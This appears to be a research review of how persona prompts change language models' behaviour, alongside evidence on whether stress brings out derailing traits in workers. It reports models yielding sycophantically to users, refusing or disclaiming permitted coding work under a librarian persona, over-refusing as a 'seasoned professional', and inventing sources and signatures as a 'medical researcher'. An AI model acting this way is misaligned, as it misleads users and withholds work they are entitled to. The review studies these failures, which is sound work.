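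### Giving the same answer twice

A model can give steady answers and still be swayed by personas. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measured steadiness and susceptibility to personas separately. They had 15 models play 100 characters and answer a 30-question questionnaire about moral values. The questions, such as how relevant a consideration is to right and wrong, are rated from 0 to 5. Each model answered every question ten times as each character.

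From these answers they calculated:

robustness = 1 / (average standard deviation when the same character answers the same question again)

susceptibility = average standard deviation between the mean answers of different characters

Robustness ranged from about 3.3 for the least robust models to about 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 33-fold difference. Claude's repeated answers varied by about 0.01 points on the questionnaire's scale, compared with about 0.3 for the least robust models. Model family explained 96% of the variation in the logarithm of robustness. Susceptibility varied far less, from 0.66 to 1.04 points, and was almost uncorrelated with robustness (−0.03).

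Claude gave nearly identical answers when it played the same character again, but different answers when the character changed. Even the least susceptible of the 15 models had its answers shift by an average of 0.66 points. Someone who tested only one persona and kept getting the same answer could easily conclude that the model was stable, even though another persona might have changed the answer.

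The ratio of 33 also depends on the set-up. Costa and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, which makes output nearly deterministic. In the OpenAI models where they varied the temperature, the differences in robustness shrank as it rose. More importantly, the ratio comes from questionnaire answers, and what a model says in character may not predict what an agent does, as Kocielnik and colleagues found with self-descriptions.

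Costa and colleagues think that susceptibility comes mainly from the first stage of training, because models from different companies learn from similar text. If so, models share the capacity to take on a character, as Marks and colleagues' account would suggest. But the measure records only how far answers move, so it can't show whether a given character moves every model in the same direction.

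### Three tests of agreeable personas

Sycophancy is the easiest failure to compare across studies, because three studies gave models an agreeable persona and measured whether the models gave in to users.

| | *The Personality Illusion* | Shah and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 12, small and large, analysed together | 13 small open models, analysed separately | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Nova Lite |
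| Persona | One sentence with three adjectives | A character sketch of 50–100 words | Three sentences |
| What the user asserts | The opposite choice in a moral dilemma | An opinion | A falsehood |
| Comparison | Default prompts | Less agreeable characters | No persona |
| Effect of agreeableness | None overall | More sycophancy in nine models, less in three | No change on Claude, 5 points more on Nova |

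The results conflict less than they seem to, because the result for Nova is compatible with either of the other findings. With 20 answers per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on Nova runs from about −24 to +34 points. The null result in *The Personality Illusion* does conflict with the strong correlations that Shah and colleagues found in most of their models.

Differences between models could explain part of this. *The Personality Illusion* gave a single estimate for all 12 models, which may have hidden opposite tendencies. In the runs without an assigned persona, large models that rated themselves more agreeable were more sycophantic, while small models that did so were less so. Both relationships were significant, but they nearly cancelled out when the researchers combined the models. An agreeable persona may also have had opposite effects in large and small models.

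Shah and colleagues provide better evidence of differences between models, because each model answered 4,950 prompts as each of 275 characters, which leaves little room for sampling noise. However, the four exceptions among the 13 models are weaker evidence than they appear. Each model rated the characters' agreeableness itself, and three of the exceptions (Qwen 3 0.6B, Gemma 3 1B and Yi 6B) gave all the characters similar ratings, with a standard deviation of .09 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. If a model can't tell a confrontational critic from an accommodating mediator, its ratings are unlikely to predict how it plays them. Qwen 3 0.6B also agreed with every opinion whichever character it played, so no persona could have made it more sycophantic.

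Nine models distinguished the characters clearly, with standard deviations of at least .16, and in eight of them the more agreeable characters were more sycophantic. In GPT-OSS 20B they were less sycophantic, but the effect was small. Moving from the lowest to the highest possible agreeableness rating would lower its sycophancy by about 7 points, while the same change would raise Llama 3.1 8B's by about 35. For these nine models, a developer could usually have guessed the direction of the effect from the wording, but not its size.

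The wording of the prompts probably also matters. Shah and colleagues used longer sketches, which gave a model more detail than three adjectives do. They also asked whether the character agreed, so the model had to answer for someone with their own opinions. Zhang and colleagues' personas described a way of working, and the model still answered as itself. This may be why most of Shah and colleagues' personas lowered sycophancy compared with no persona, while all the trait personas raised it on Nova.

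The tests also measure different things. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes between agreeing with false claims, uncritically adopting a user's judgements, and going along with a user's emotions. Zhang and colleagues tested the first, while the moral dilemmas and opinions in the other studies are closer to the second.

In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) show that a model can look firm or compliant depending on the kind of question the researcher picks. They asked eight recent models 200 questions, without personas, and had a scripted user push for a particular answer over three turns. By the last turn, the models had adopted the user's position on 1.3% of well-established facts, 13.1% of contested policy and moral questions, 29.7% of difficult logic puzzles and 77.0% of personal choices.

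Yang and colleagues then fitted a statistical model of when the language models gave in and measured how much worse it fitted without each factor. Leaving out the kind of question reduced the fit (McFadden's R², on a scale from 0 to 1) by 0.485, leaving out the model family by 0.139, and leaving out the style of pressure by 0.009. The comparison partly reflects the choice of questions, which they deliberately made very different. Still, it suggests that two studies of the same model could get different results on sycophancy just because one used questions about facts and the other used questions about opinions.

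This also limits what we can conclude about Claude from the alignment-floor study. Its test used false statements about matters of fact, where a well-trained model should be hardest to sway. Yang and colleagues found that models differed widely on contested policy and personal choices, which have no checkable answer. None of these studies tested whether a persona makes Claude more willing to endorse a user's bad plan, which is the more likely situation for an agent that advises or acts for a client.

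### Whether newer models resist personas

Stronger training could make a model harder to mislead, but it could also make it better at playing an assigned persona. Evidence for each effect comes from different kinds of task.

Newer models seem less vulnerable to harm from personas on questions they can check. Yang and colleagues found that models gave in to pressure on 35.5% of the difficult puzzles they couldn't solve but only 3.5% of those they could. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna never gave in when allowed to reason at maximum effort. With reasoning switched off, they gave in in 12.5% and 19.2% of cases on the difficult puzzles. These experiments involved no personas, so applying the results to personas is an inference. Yang and colleagues also say that personas affect strongly aligned models less, but they cite Zhang and colleagues for this.

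On questions of judgement, the evidence leans slightly the other way. Costa and colleagues found that larger models within a series were somewhat more susceptible to personas, though the trend was not significant (p = 0.15). Vicente, who co-wrote the study, presents the trend as a finding in an article for businesses, *When Your AI Assistant Starts Playing a Role*, and explains that a more capable model is a better role-player. The explanation is plausible, but the data don't establish the trend. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found something similar when they told models that they were uneducated, or had a school or university education. The accuracy of the largest Llama and Gemma models often rose with the stated level of education, while smaller models mostly showed no clear relationship. The Qwen models mostly showed none at any size, so size alone doesn't make a model enact its persona.

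A developer also cannot assume that a company's next model will behave like its last one. Kocielnik and colleagues asked models about their intentions and then gave them the task in the same conversation. Claude 4.5 Haiku's answers predicted its behaviour, with a correlation of .75. For the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet the correlation was −.53, so it tended to do the opposite of what it had said. Neither model had an assigned persona.

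## Whether failures match the assigned job or expertise

A job title suggests how an agent might fail more clearly than a word like "thorough" does. A tax lawyer, for example, would probably decline to diagnose a rash. Role personas are therefore the easiest personas to test for whether failures match the description. If they do, the agent should lack the knowledge that someone in that job would lack, turn down the work they would turn down, and overdo what they tend to overdo.

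### Expert personas and knowledge

In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether an expert persona makes a model more accurate. They gave six OpenAI and Google models 198 PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and 300 questions in engineering, law and chemistry. Eight of their personas were experts, such as "a world-class expert in Physics". Three had little knowledge: a layperson, a young child, and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. Each model answered each question 25 times under each prompt, because answers vary from run to run.

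On the science questions, no expert persona reliably raised accuracy, even when the expert's field matched the question. On the second set, expert personas produced no significant gains in five of the six models, and accuracy fell significantly in nine cases. All five expert personas helped Gemini 2.0 Flash, the engineer by 8.9 percentage points, but Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain. The standard system prompt already described every model as "a very intelligent assistant", so the experiment measured the effect of adding a specific field of expertise to that general praise.

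Personas that know little had more effect than expert personas. All three lowered o4-mini's accuracy on the science questions, and the toddler lowered GPT-4o's. This asymmetry makes sense because a prompt can lead a model to leave out what it has learned but can't supply facts that it hasn't. However, the young child persona unexpectedly raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 points. Basil and colleagues call this a quirk of the model, but it could also be chance, since there were dozens of comparisons.

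Other research mostly agrees that expertise in a prompt adds little. In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' tests, expert personas did not do significantly worse than no persona in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. When Gemma-2-27B played a narrow specialist, it did significantly worse on 22% of tasks and improved on half as many. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) covered 192 personas and seven models, and found that expert personas were often not the best choice for questions in their own field.

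*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found a clearer loss. On a test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a short expert persona and to 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral-7B correctly worked out the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when playing a mathematics expert.

Medicine may be an exception. In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, GPT-4 did better as its role became more specialised, from medical assistant to neurologist to "expert epileptologist", a gain of 13.68%. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making*, a review, cites a study in which a short expert persona raised accuracy on a dental guideline from 83.6% to 90.0% across seven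 models. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared prompts on 1,140 open-ended questions and also found that expert roles worked best in advisory fields such as medicine and psychology, though the overall differences were small. Perhaps a role helps the model apply the right professional conventions, which matter more for a guideline than for a physics problem. But GPT-4's confidence also rose by 9% in the epilepsy study, so it may have stated its remaining mistakes with more certainty.

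### Declining work outside the role

Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in a more recognisable way when its expert persona came from an unrelated field. It declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question (42%), usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. A real expert from another field might reasonably do the same, since people with a PhD in the relevant field score 65% on these science questions, while skilled people from other fields score 34% even with web access. But the persona hadn't changed the model's knowledge, so the refusal was a failure for a user who wanted an answer.

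Basil and colleagues report frequent refusals only for this model. Even this model's behavior didn't consistently match what its persona would know. A young child has less reason than an economist to attempt PhD-level chemistry, yet the young child was the persona that raised accuracy.

*The Librarian Who Refused to Code* tested models on practical work instead of exam questions. The researchers prepared 12 programming tasks in Python and TypeScript. In four, the model had to restructure working code; in four, fix a bug; and in four, write a program from a specification. They ran each task five times under each of four prompts on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which produced 480 answers. One prompt had no persona, two described software engineers, and one described a research librarian called Linnea. Linnea's description did not mention code, caution or turning down requests.

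With the librarian persona, 55 of Opus's 60 answers included a disclaimer, such as that the writer was not a software developer, and 12 contained no code. One of those 12 read, "I think you've got the wrong Linnea, or at least the wrong desk." Opus's average share of tests passed fell from 92% to 67%. GPT-5.5's 59 answers contained no disclaimers or refusals (the researchers excluded one other answer that hit a length limit), and its score fell only from 97% to 95%.

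An answer without code scores zero, so the 12 refusals could account for up to 20 of the 25 points that Opus lost. The disclaimers themselves had little effect on scores. Answers that included both a disclaimer and code averaged about 83%, compared with 87% for the five answers without a disclaimer.

All 12 refusals came from tasks that asked for a new program. Opus refused every time on two of the TypeScript tasks and twice on one in Python, but it never refused to fix or restructure existing code. Expecting a librarian to decline programming would not have predicted this split, since debugging a stranger's program takes as much skill as writing one. Helping may have seemed less out of character when the model had existing code to work on. Because the refusals came from only three tasks, the overall rate of one in five depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

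The librarian persona was originally a control for the length of the persona text, and the researchers decided how to count disclaimers and refusals only after reading the answers. When they allowed for the small number of tasks, persona effects on correctness no longer differed significantly between the models (p = 0.12). The difference in disclaimers, 55 of 60 against none of 59, is much too large to be chance, but it comes from one persona and two models.

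A role can also call for refusals. Hu and colleagues gave models a "Safety Monitor" persona and tested them with prompts designed to get around safety training. On one set of these attacks, the refusal rate rose from 53.2% to 70.9%. As with the librarian, a developer could have predicted the increase from the job title, but here the refusals were correct.

### Explaining too much

Maya, one of the two engineers in the librarian study, likes to break large functions into parts and define explicit interfaces. This persona made Opus's answers 16% longer without making the code more correct, while GPT-5.5's answers became 3% shorter. The other engineer, Ron, prefers minimal code, and his persona shortened both models' answers, by 30% and 25%. But Ron was described as usually writing shorter code than his teammates, so the models may simply have followed that description.

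*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* provides much more data on what professional personas add to an answer. Models answered real users' requests with and without the persona. Each request came with one to three constraints that a program could check, and a simulated user continued the conversation for up to five turns. The table shows scores without and with the persona.

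| Model | All constraints met | Expert depth (1–5) | Avoids unsupported specifics (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9% → 52.4% | 2.56 → 3.55 | 4.63 → 4.51 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3% → 53.4% | 2.84 → 3.76 | 4.70 → 4.62 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80.3% → 53.2% | 2.93 → 3.91 | 4.73 → 4.74 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5% → 55.6% | 3.24 → 4.20 | 4.78 → 4.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% → 58.3% | 3.45 → 3.83 | 4.88 → 4.93 |
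| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% → 58.0% | 3.26 → 3.25 | 4.78 → 4.73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% → 60.1% | 3.28 → 3.80 | 4.72 → 4.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% → 58.9% | 1.99 → 2.04 | 4.80 → 4.76 |

A language model graded expert depth and unsupported specifics, and judges from three other companies agreed on the direction of both changes in a sample of 200 pairs. The small rise in unsupported specifics disappeared after the researchers adjusted for answer length, since longer answers have more room for invented detail. The same adjustment hardly changed the decline in following explicit constraints. Models mostly broke rules about the body of the text, such as required words or length, and did better with rules about its outer form, such as a title.

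One user asked for a regular expression (a pattern for searching text) to find mentions of a thirteenth-month salary in German, and banned commas from the response. Without a persona, the model returned only the expression. As an "analyst", it added an introduction, a breakdown and a usage note, which contained four commas. It mentioned the ban but applied it only to the expression. The user hadn't asked for the expression alone, so the explanation would have been acceptable without the commas. A reader might well expect an analyst to explain too much, but could equally expect one to be precise about the rules.

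In another case, the user asked for a detailed medical case study of a named woman, with references to images and photos. Without a persona, the model refused because the images didn't exist and some of the content was personal, and it offered to write a modified version. As a "Medical Researcher", it wrote the case study and invented hip measurements, a journal article and a doctor's signature. Its scores for expert depth and for following proper procedure rose from 1 to 5, while its score for avoiding unsupported specifics fell from 5 to 2.6. The persona gave the answer the format of a researcher's work but not the standards, since a real medical researcher should be less willing than most people to invent a source.

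These cases are illustrations, and the averages pool all the roles users assigned, so neither can show whether, for example, analysts break more rules than copy editors, who should be good at punctuation. Every model did worse on the constraints, which looks more like an effect of role-play in general than of any particular job.

### Emergency doctors and routine patients

Medical roles allow a more direct test, because the same role can suit one group of patients and not another. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) assigned five medical language models the role of emergency physician or emergency nurse. The models read 1,466 cases of suspected stroke from an emergency department and 201 routine cases. For each case, they chose among staying home, seeking routine care and seeking emergency care.

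The emergency roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points in the emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 in the routine ones. The paper's abstract describes the gain and the loss as comparable, but on these figures the loss is about half the gain.

Both changes could come from a single tendency to label patients as emergencies. Suppose that 90 of 100 patients with a suspected stroke need emergency care, but only 10 of 100 routine patients do. A model that labels everyone an emergency would score 90% on the first group and 10% on the second without any medical skill. Abdullahi and colleagues found that medical roles made models choose the emergency label more often, by up to 21 percentage points. One would expect this failure from somebody who handles emergencies all day, even though the prompt named only the job.

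The persona isn't the only cause of unnecessary referrals. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with practising physicians on more than 6,000 clinical scenarios and found that the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, even when the text was unaltered. An emergency role may therefore strengthen a tendency the model already has.

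Adding a trait to the job made the result harder to predict. A cautious emergency doctor should overrate urgency more often than a bold one. Abdullahi and colleagues divided the number of patients a model rated too urgent by the number it rated not urgent enough. For HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, this ratio was 0.01 with the plain physician persona and 0.14 with the cautious one, so the model still mostly underrated urgency when it erred. The cautious wording also raised the ratio in two other models, but in the remaining two, the ratio was higher with the bold wording than with the cautious wording.

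The researchers also tested open-ended questions from patients. Answers given under medical personas generally ranked higher for safety, with some exceptions. In a category about practising medicine without a licence, HuatuoGPT-o1-70B's answers ranked as safer and more helpful without a persona than with the physician persona. This failure fits the assigned role, since telling a model that it is a doctor could encourage it to act like one.

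### Unclear requests and conflicting goals

Most of these tasks contained little real ambiguity. The exam questions each had one correct answer. The programming tasks each listed at least three ambiguities, along with how to resolve them. In the triage cases, the right choice could be uncertain, but the model had to pick one of three letters and couldn't ask for more information.

Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) tested unclear requests in *R²A*. Their persona was a "seasoned professional" who is accountable for outcomes, with four rules that each had a limit. One rule was to ask for missing information before starting work, but otherwise to proceed directly. With this persona, Qwen3-8B recognised 82% of the requests that needed clarifying, up from 71%. It also asked unnecessary questions, so the share of clear requests that it answered directly fell from 73% to 54%. On a set of requests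 that a model should accept, its refusal rate rose from 21% to 70%.

This looks like the overuse of a strength that derailer researchers describe, since a careful professional who checks too much is a familiar type. But the prompt mentioned checking, so this failure is weak evidence that the model inferred it from the job. Surprisingly, the model didn't apply the limits in the same prompt. Zhang, You and colleagues also tried 164 variants that changed how strongly the rules called for intervention. Variants that made the model better at intervening when necessary generally also made it intervene more when unnecessary.

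Another rule told the model not to give in to pressure or flattery when it had evidence. In a test where a user argued against its position, the change went against this explicit instruction: the model gave in slightly sooner with the persona than without it, after an average of 2.5 turns instead of 2.8.

*Decomposing Persona Prompts for Simulated Clinical Reasoning* (Harada, 2026) studied conflicting goals. GPT-5.2 Pro read 28 invented emergency cases as a clinician who was either busy or had plenty of time, and who put either safety or efficiency first. In four of the cases, the quick treatment was dangerous unless the doctor ruled something out first. For example, one patient with chest pain might have had a tear in the main artery, which makes anti-clotting drugs unsafe. The busy, efficient clinician skipped the necessary check in all eight runs of these cases, and the other three personas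 never did. It was easy to predict which persona would fail, but its prompt had asked for speed and economy. The eight failures also come from only four cases, each run twice.

In the other studies, the role conflicted with the request. The librarian was told to supply code, and the analyst had to explain something without using commas. The analyst test left out constraints that contradicted each other or the task, so it doesn't show how a persona affects the choice between two incompatible instructions. The medical researcher had a harder problem because the user wanted references to images that didn't exist.

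### Which failures a reader could have predicted

The table sorts the results by whether they match what the role suggests.

| Persona | Predicted failure | Opposite direction | No clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert in the question's field | | Lower accuracy on general knowledge in open models | Most models on hard exam questions |
| Expert in an unrelated field | Gemini 2.5 Flash declines | | |
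| Person who knows little | o4-mini loses accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash gains as a young child | |
| Librarian asked for code | Opus disclaims and sometimes refuses | | GPT-5.5 |
| Analyst | Explains too much and breaks a rule | | |
| Medical researcher | | Invents sources | |
| Emergency clinician, routine patients | Lower accuracy, more emergency labels | | |
| Cautious emergency doctor | Three models shift towards overrating urgency | Two models | |
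| Seasoned professional | Asks and refuses too much | Gives in sooner | |
| Busy, efficient clinician | Skips a safety check | | |

Predicted failures are the largest group in the table, but the table makes the claim that failures match the persona look stronger than it is. Whoever wrote the expectations already knew the results, and for several personas the opposite expectation would have been just as reasonable. The prompts for the seasoned professional and the busy clinician also described the behaviour in question. Leaving those two aside, the best support for the claim comes from the out-of-field experts, the librarian and the emergency clinicians, whose prompts named a job or described a person without mentioning the failure.

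In the first two of those cases, a developer could have guessed how an agent would fail but not whether it would, because one model declined the work and others did it. The professions that Cao and colleagues assigned to agents for household tasks were even less help in predicting failures, since being a "developer" has no obvious bearing on finding objects in a house.

A fairer test would have people predict the failures from the job titles alone and would include deliberately unclear requests. Only one experiment here measured how a model handles missing information, and its persona text included instructions on what to do, so the experiment can't show the effect of a job title alone.

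## Whether stress brings out derailers in people

The busy, efficient clinician in Harada's experiment skipped a safety check because it was prompted to work quickly. Derailer researchers make a stronger claim about people, that pressure brings out weaknesses that otherwise stay hidden. If that isn't true of people, we have less reason to expect it of agents.

Companies that sell the Hogan Development Survey (HDS) often treat it as settled that stress brings out derailers. PPI's *Hogan Development Survey*, a distributor's product page, says that the questionnaire measures "a person's tendencies when under stress". The publisher's own *FAQ Blog Series* is more careful, saying that stressful jobs such as management "may" elicit more derailing behaviour than routine ones. Hogan Assessments' *Working with Derailers*, an article for coaches, says that performance rises with stress up to a peak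 and then falls, as people rely on habit, pay less attention to others and show derailing behaviour. It adds that derailers can also appear when people are relaxed, and that some people may show them most of the time.

With that addition, the theory fits almost any observation. A manager who bullies people confirms it whether or not there is a crisis. A testable claim is that high and low scorers differ more under stress than without it.

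### Why an average link is not enough

Suppose two employees each work 250 days a year, 50 of them stressful. One breaks a rule on 4% of both stressful and calm days. The other never breaks one on a calm day but does so on 20% of stressful days. Both break ten rules a year. If both score high on Mischievous, the score predicts their misconduct equally well, although stress matters for only one of them.

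The same point holds in general. Suppose a person's behaviour on a given day is:

behaviour = a + b × trait + c × stress + d × trait × stress

The coefficient d is the interaction, and the claim about derailers is that d is positive. If everybody faces the same average stress S, the average over a year is:

average behaviour = (a + cS) + (b + dS) × trait

A study that compares people's averages can estimate only the sum b + dS. It can't distinguish a trait that always does some harm (b is large and d is zero) from one that does harm only under stress (b is zero and d is large). No published study seems to have separated the two by measuring HDS scores and then varying people's stress or tracking it over time. *The Dark Side of Resilience and Burnout* (Treglown, Palaiou and colleagues, 2016) probably comes closest, with HDS scores from 451 ambulance staff being assessed for work at terror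 attacks and other high-threat incidents. Staff who scored high on Excitable or Cautious reported more burnout from work (correlations of .41 and .39). Together, the eleven scales explained 24% of the variance in burnout beyond what age and gender explained. But burnout results from long-term stress, and the researchers measured it only once, so moody people may burn out sooner, or exhausted people may describe themselves as moody. The study also didn't record how the staff behaved under strain.

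Researchers who do measure stressors mostly study the Dark Triad. Narcissism corresponds roughly to the HDS scale Bold, and psychopathy to Mischievous, but we can infer little about perfectionists or people-pleasers from the evidence below.

### Cues or exhaustion

Psychologists have two main explanations for why a trait might show more under stress. One is trait activation theory, which Tett and Burnett introduced in 2003. It holds that a trait shows in behaviour only when the situation offers a relevant cue. Czopek (2026) writes in *Moderators and mediators in the relationship between Dark Triad traits* that people act on a trait when their surroundings make the behaviour appropriate, expected or rewarded. For example, a manipulative employee can exploit a vague job description, but a short-tempered one would find little in it to react to.

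A cue doesn't have to be stressful to bring out a derailer. *Shadows in the Office*, a set of conference papers by Diller, Gruda and colleagues, summarises a diary study of 100 employees over 10 days. Recognition brought out the side of narcissism that seeks admiration, and employees helped others more. Rudeness from others brought out the side that competes with rivals, and employees were ruder in return.

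The rival explanation is that people hold back harmful impulses through self-control, which tires with use. The Hogans' idea that self-monitoring weakens under load is a version of this. If this explanation is right, any demanding task should bring out a person's bad habits, even if the task is unrelated to those habits, and rest should help.

In *Being 'in Control' May Make You Lose Control*, Joosten, van Dijke and colleagues tested the exhaustion account on 78 students at a Dutch university, each of whom was told they would lead a group. The students first spent five minutes clicking on every letter e in a text. Some then kept doing this, while the others had to suppress the new habit and skip any e that had another vowel in certain nearby positions. Afterwards, all of them rated how acceptable it would be to do things such as publicly embarrass someone.

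Among students who attached less importance to being a moral person, the tiring version of the task made such acts seem more acceptable (a standardised coefficient of .24). Among those who attached more importance to it, the effect was −.21 and not significant. Joosten and colleagues conclude that a strong moral identity protects leaders from exhaustion, but if it only protected them, the second coefficient should be near zero. The two coefficients are nearly equal and opposite, so the tiring task had almost no effect on average. The students also only rated these acts and didn't commit any.

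Joosten and colleagues' second study is better evidence about conduct. It covered 100 supervisors in Dutch organisations, each rated by a colleague. Colleagues reported worse behaviour from supervisors who said they often had little energy if those supervisors had a weak moral identity (.52), but not if they had a strong one (−.09). However, the study measured how tired supervisors felt in general, not how much work they had. Quarrels at work could also have caused both the tiredness and the bad behaviour.

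Large replications have found little support for the exhaustion account. In 2016, Hagger and colleagues tested it in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants, using a computer version of the letter task. The task worsened performance on a later test of self-control by only 0.04 standard deviations, and the confidence interval included zero. Hagger had also led the 2010 review that Joosten and colleagues cite in support of the effect. In 2021, Vohs and colleagues reported a similarly nonsignificant effect of 0.06 standard deviations from 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants. These results don't rule out that months of overwork weaken self-control, because a few minutes of clicking may be too little to tire anyone, but the laboratory evidence can no longer count as support for the idea.

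Evidence from workplaces is mixed. In *Daily Work Role Stressors and Dark Triad States*, Nübold, van Gils and Zacher (2022) expected unclear or conflicting demands to make employees more manipulative, grandiose or callous by using up their self-control during the day. Their two diary studies, one over 5 workdays and one over 10, found no support for this role of self-control.

Sleep research supports the exhaustion account more. *Rise of the Dark Side* argues that people need rest to regulate their behaviour and links employees' perception of their sleep to dark states at work. According to PsyPost's *Poor sleep can bring out the dark side of personality at work*, 103 workers in Belgium and Argentina rated their sleep each morning for 10 days and their own narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy each afternoon. But people who have slept badly may see everything more negatively, including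 their own behaviour.

### How consistent the interactions are

Czopek's review covers nine studies that apply trait activation theory to the Dark Triad at work. The table lists its results for situations that resemble stressors. The last column shows how each situation changed the link between the trait and the behaviour.

| Situation | Trait | Behaviour | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict with co-workers | Psychopathy | Misconduct | Stronger |
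| Abusive boss | Psychopathy | Misconduct | Stronger |
| Deceptive surroundings | Psychopathy | Exploiting subordinates | Stronger |
| Deceptive surroundings | Machiavellianism | Exploiting subordinates | Disappears |
| Deceptive surroundings | Narcissism | Exploiting subordinates | No change |
| Employer breaks promises | Narcissism | Thinking of leaving | Stronger |
| Employer breaks promises | Narcissism | Neglecting work | No change |
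| Competitive climate | Narcissism | Self-serving leadership | Stronger |
| Technological uncertainty | Narcissism | Working for improvements | Stronger |
| Weakly enforced rules | Machiavellianism | Abusing subordinates | Stronger |

The link became stronger in seven of the ten cases, including all three for psychopathy. But stress doesn't always turn an unpleasant trait into a failure. In one of the seven cases, the result was useful to the employer. During the COVID-19 pandemic, narcissistic employees at high-tech firms felt more responsible for improving how things worked, probably because they wanted recognition.

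Exhaustion doesn't easily explain the results for deceptive surroundings, because the same situation affected three traits in three different ways. Trait activation theory allows for such differences, but it may be too flexible to predict them. Machiavellian managers exploited their subordinates only when they saw little deception around them, and Czopek suggests that they prefer predictable settings. Other researchers have argued that Machiavellians do best under uncertainty, because it gives them room to manipulate. The theory may be able to explain either pattern after the fact.

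The review probably also makes the interactions look more reliable than they are. Czopek searched for papers that mention trait activation in their titles, abstracts or keywords, and researchers who find no interaction have less reason to mention trait activation there. Czopek also included only open-access papers, which cut the results from 25 to 6 in one database and from 61 to 26 in the other. Seven of the nine studies relied entirely on self-reports, as Czopek acknowledges.

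### Conflict

Of the three stressors, conflict has the strongest evidence. In Nübold and colleagues' diary study, employees were more likely to behave in ways typical of dark traits on days with more role conflict than usual, meaning that their job made incompatible demands on them. Stable differences between employees can't explain this, because the study compares people with themselves. But the study doesn't show which came first, since somebody who manipulates colleagues may face conflicting demands as a result. It also shows only that employees behaved worse on average when conflict was higher (c in the equation above), not that the link was stronger for those with dark traits (d).

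*Rotten apples in bad barrels* (Carter and colleagues, 2024) tested for that interaction in three studies across two countries. Misconduct rose with psychopathy at an increasing rate, and the rise was steeper when employees had bad relationships at work. According to Czopek, the interaction coefficients in one of the studies were .21 for conflict with co-workers and .27 for an abusive boss. Conflict here means personal hostility, not incompatible demands. Employees reported their own psychopathy, conflicts and misconduct, and those high in psychopathy may start many of the conflicts they report.

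A threat to someone's position seems to work similarly. In *Fear is the path to the dark side* (2026), leaders who feared losing power were more abusive towards subordinates, and the link was stronger in more Machiavellian leaders. This held in an experiment where 365 leaders responded to a business scenario, and in a field study of 546 leaders and 1,718 of their subordinates. *The complexity of Machiavellian leaders* casts some doubt on this. Among 175 supervisors with 763 subordinates, the more Machiavellian ones saw more threats to the hierarchy, but this apparently didn't make them more abusive.

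Results for competition depend on the trait. Another paper in Diller and colleagues' collection used data from 121 pairs of co-workers and found that psychopathy predicted misconduct more strongly in competitive workplaces. Competition may not have caused this difference, because people with dark traits may seek out competitive workplaces. *The Dark Triad and Competitive Psychological Climate at Work* found signs of this for narcissism and psychopathy. Among employees who changed employers, those traits were more strongly related to a move towards a more competitive climate. *Can Job Stressors Activate Amoral Manipulation?* (Ma, Petrou and colleagues, 2022) found no interaction between competition and a manipulative disposition.

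### Ambiguity

Ambiguity doesn't seem to make people in general behave worse, but it may affect those who are already inclined to manipulate others. Nübold and colleagues found no effect of role ambiguity on dark behaviour. Ma and colleagues found no average effect either, but they also tested whether the effect depended on the person.

The study surveyed 111 Dutch employees at the end of each working week for five weeks and collected 446 reports. A questionnaire at the start measured how willing each person was to be unethical for personal gain. The weekly surveys measured ambiguity by asking whether employees had known their responsibilities and how to do their job, and manipulation by asking whether they had done things such as lie to keep an advantage over others. The interaction between the trait and that week's ambiguity was .214, with a 95% interval from .075 to .370. For people one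 standard deviation above the average on the trait, each extra point of ambiguity on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.21 more points of manipulation. For people one standard deviation below, the slope was slightly negative and not significant.

The effect is small. Ambiguity varied by only about half a point from week to week for a typical employee, so an unusually unclear week would raise a high scorer's manipulation by about 0.1 points. Only 22 of the employees scored that high. Ma and colleagues also predicted interactions for unfair treatment and competition, but found none.

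Part of the effect may come from the scale. The average manipulation score was 1.56 and the lowest possible answer is 1, so people with honest dispositions had little room to score lower in a good week, and perhaps nothing to report in a bad one. Such a scale can produce an interaction just because one group's answers barely move. But the weekly scores at least varied within people, and the result matches the finding in Czopek's review that Machiavellian leaders were more abusive where rules were weak.

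These studies measured ambiguity about what a person's job is. None tested unclear requests, where a cautious person might ask too many questions and a bold one might guess.

### Deadlines

There is no direct evidence that deadlines bring out derailers. The closest evidence comes from the tired supervisors in Joosten and colleagues' survey, but tiredness has many causes besides time pressure. They warn organisations against overloading managers with decisions, although neither of their studies measured workload. The warning depends on the exhaustion account, which has replicated poorly.

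Trait activation theory would predict an effect mainly for traits related to time or accuracy. A deadline should matter most to a perfectionist, for example, because it forces a choice between finishing and checking. Nobody has tested this with the Diligent scale. In Treglown and colleagues' data, Diligent scores were unrelated to burnout (a correlation of .01), and diligent staff described themselves as slightly more resilient (.15). These results don't suggest that perfectionists cope badly with a stressful job, but perfectionists may cope by checking everything and leaving their colleagues to deal with the delay.

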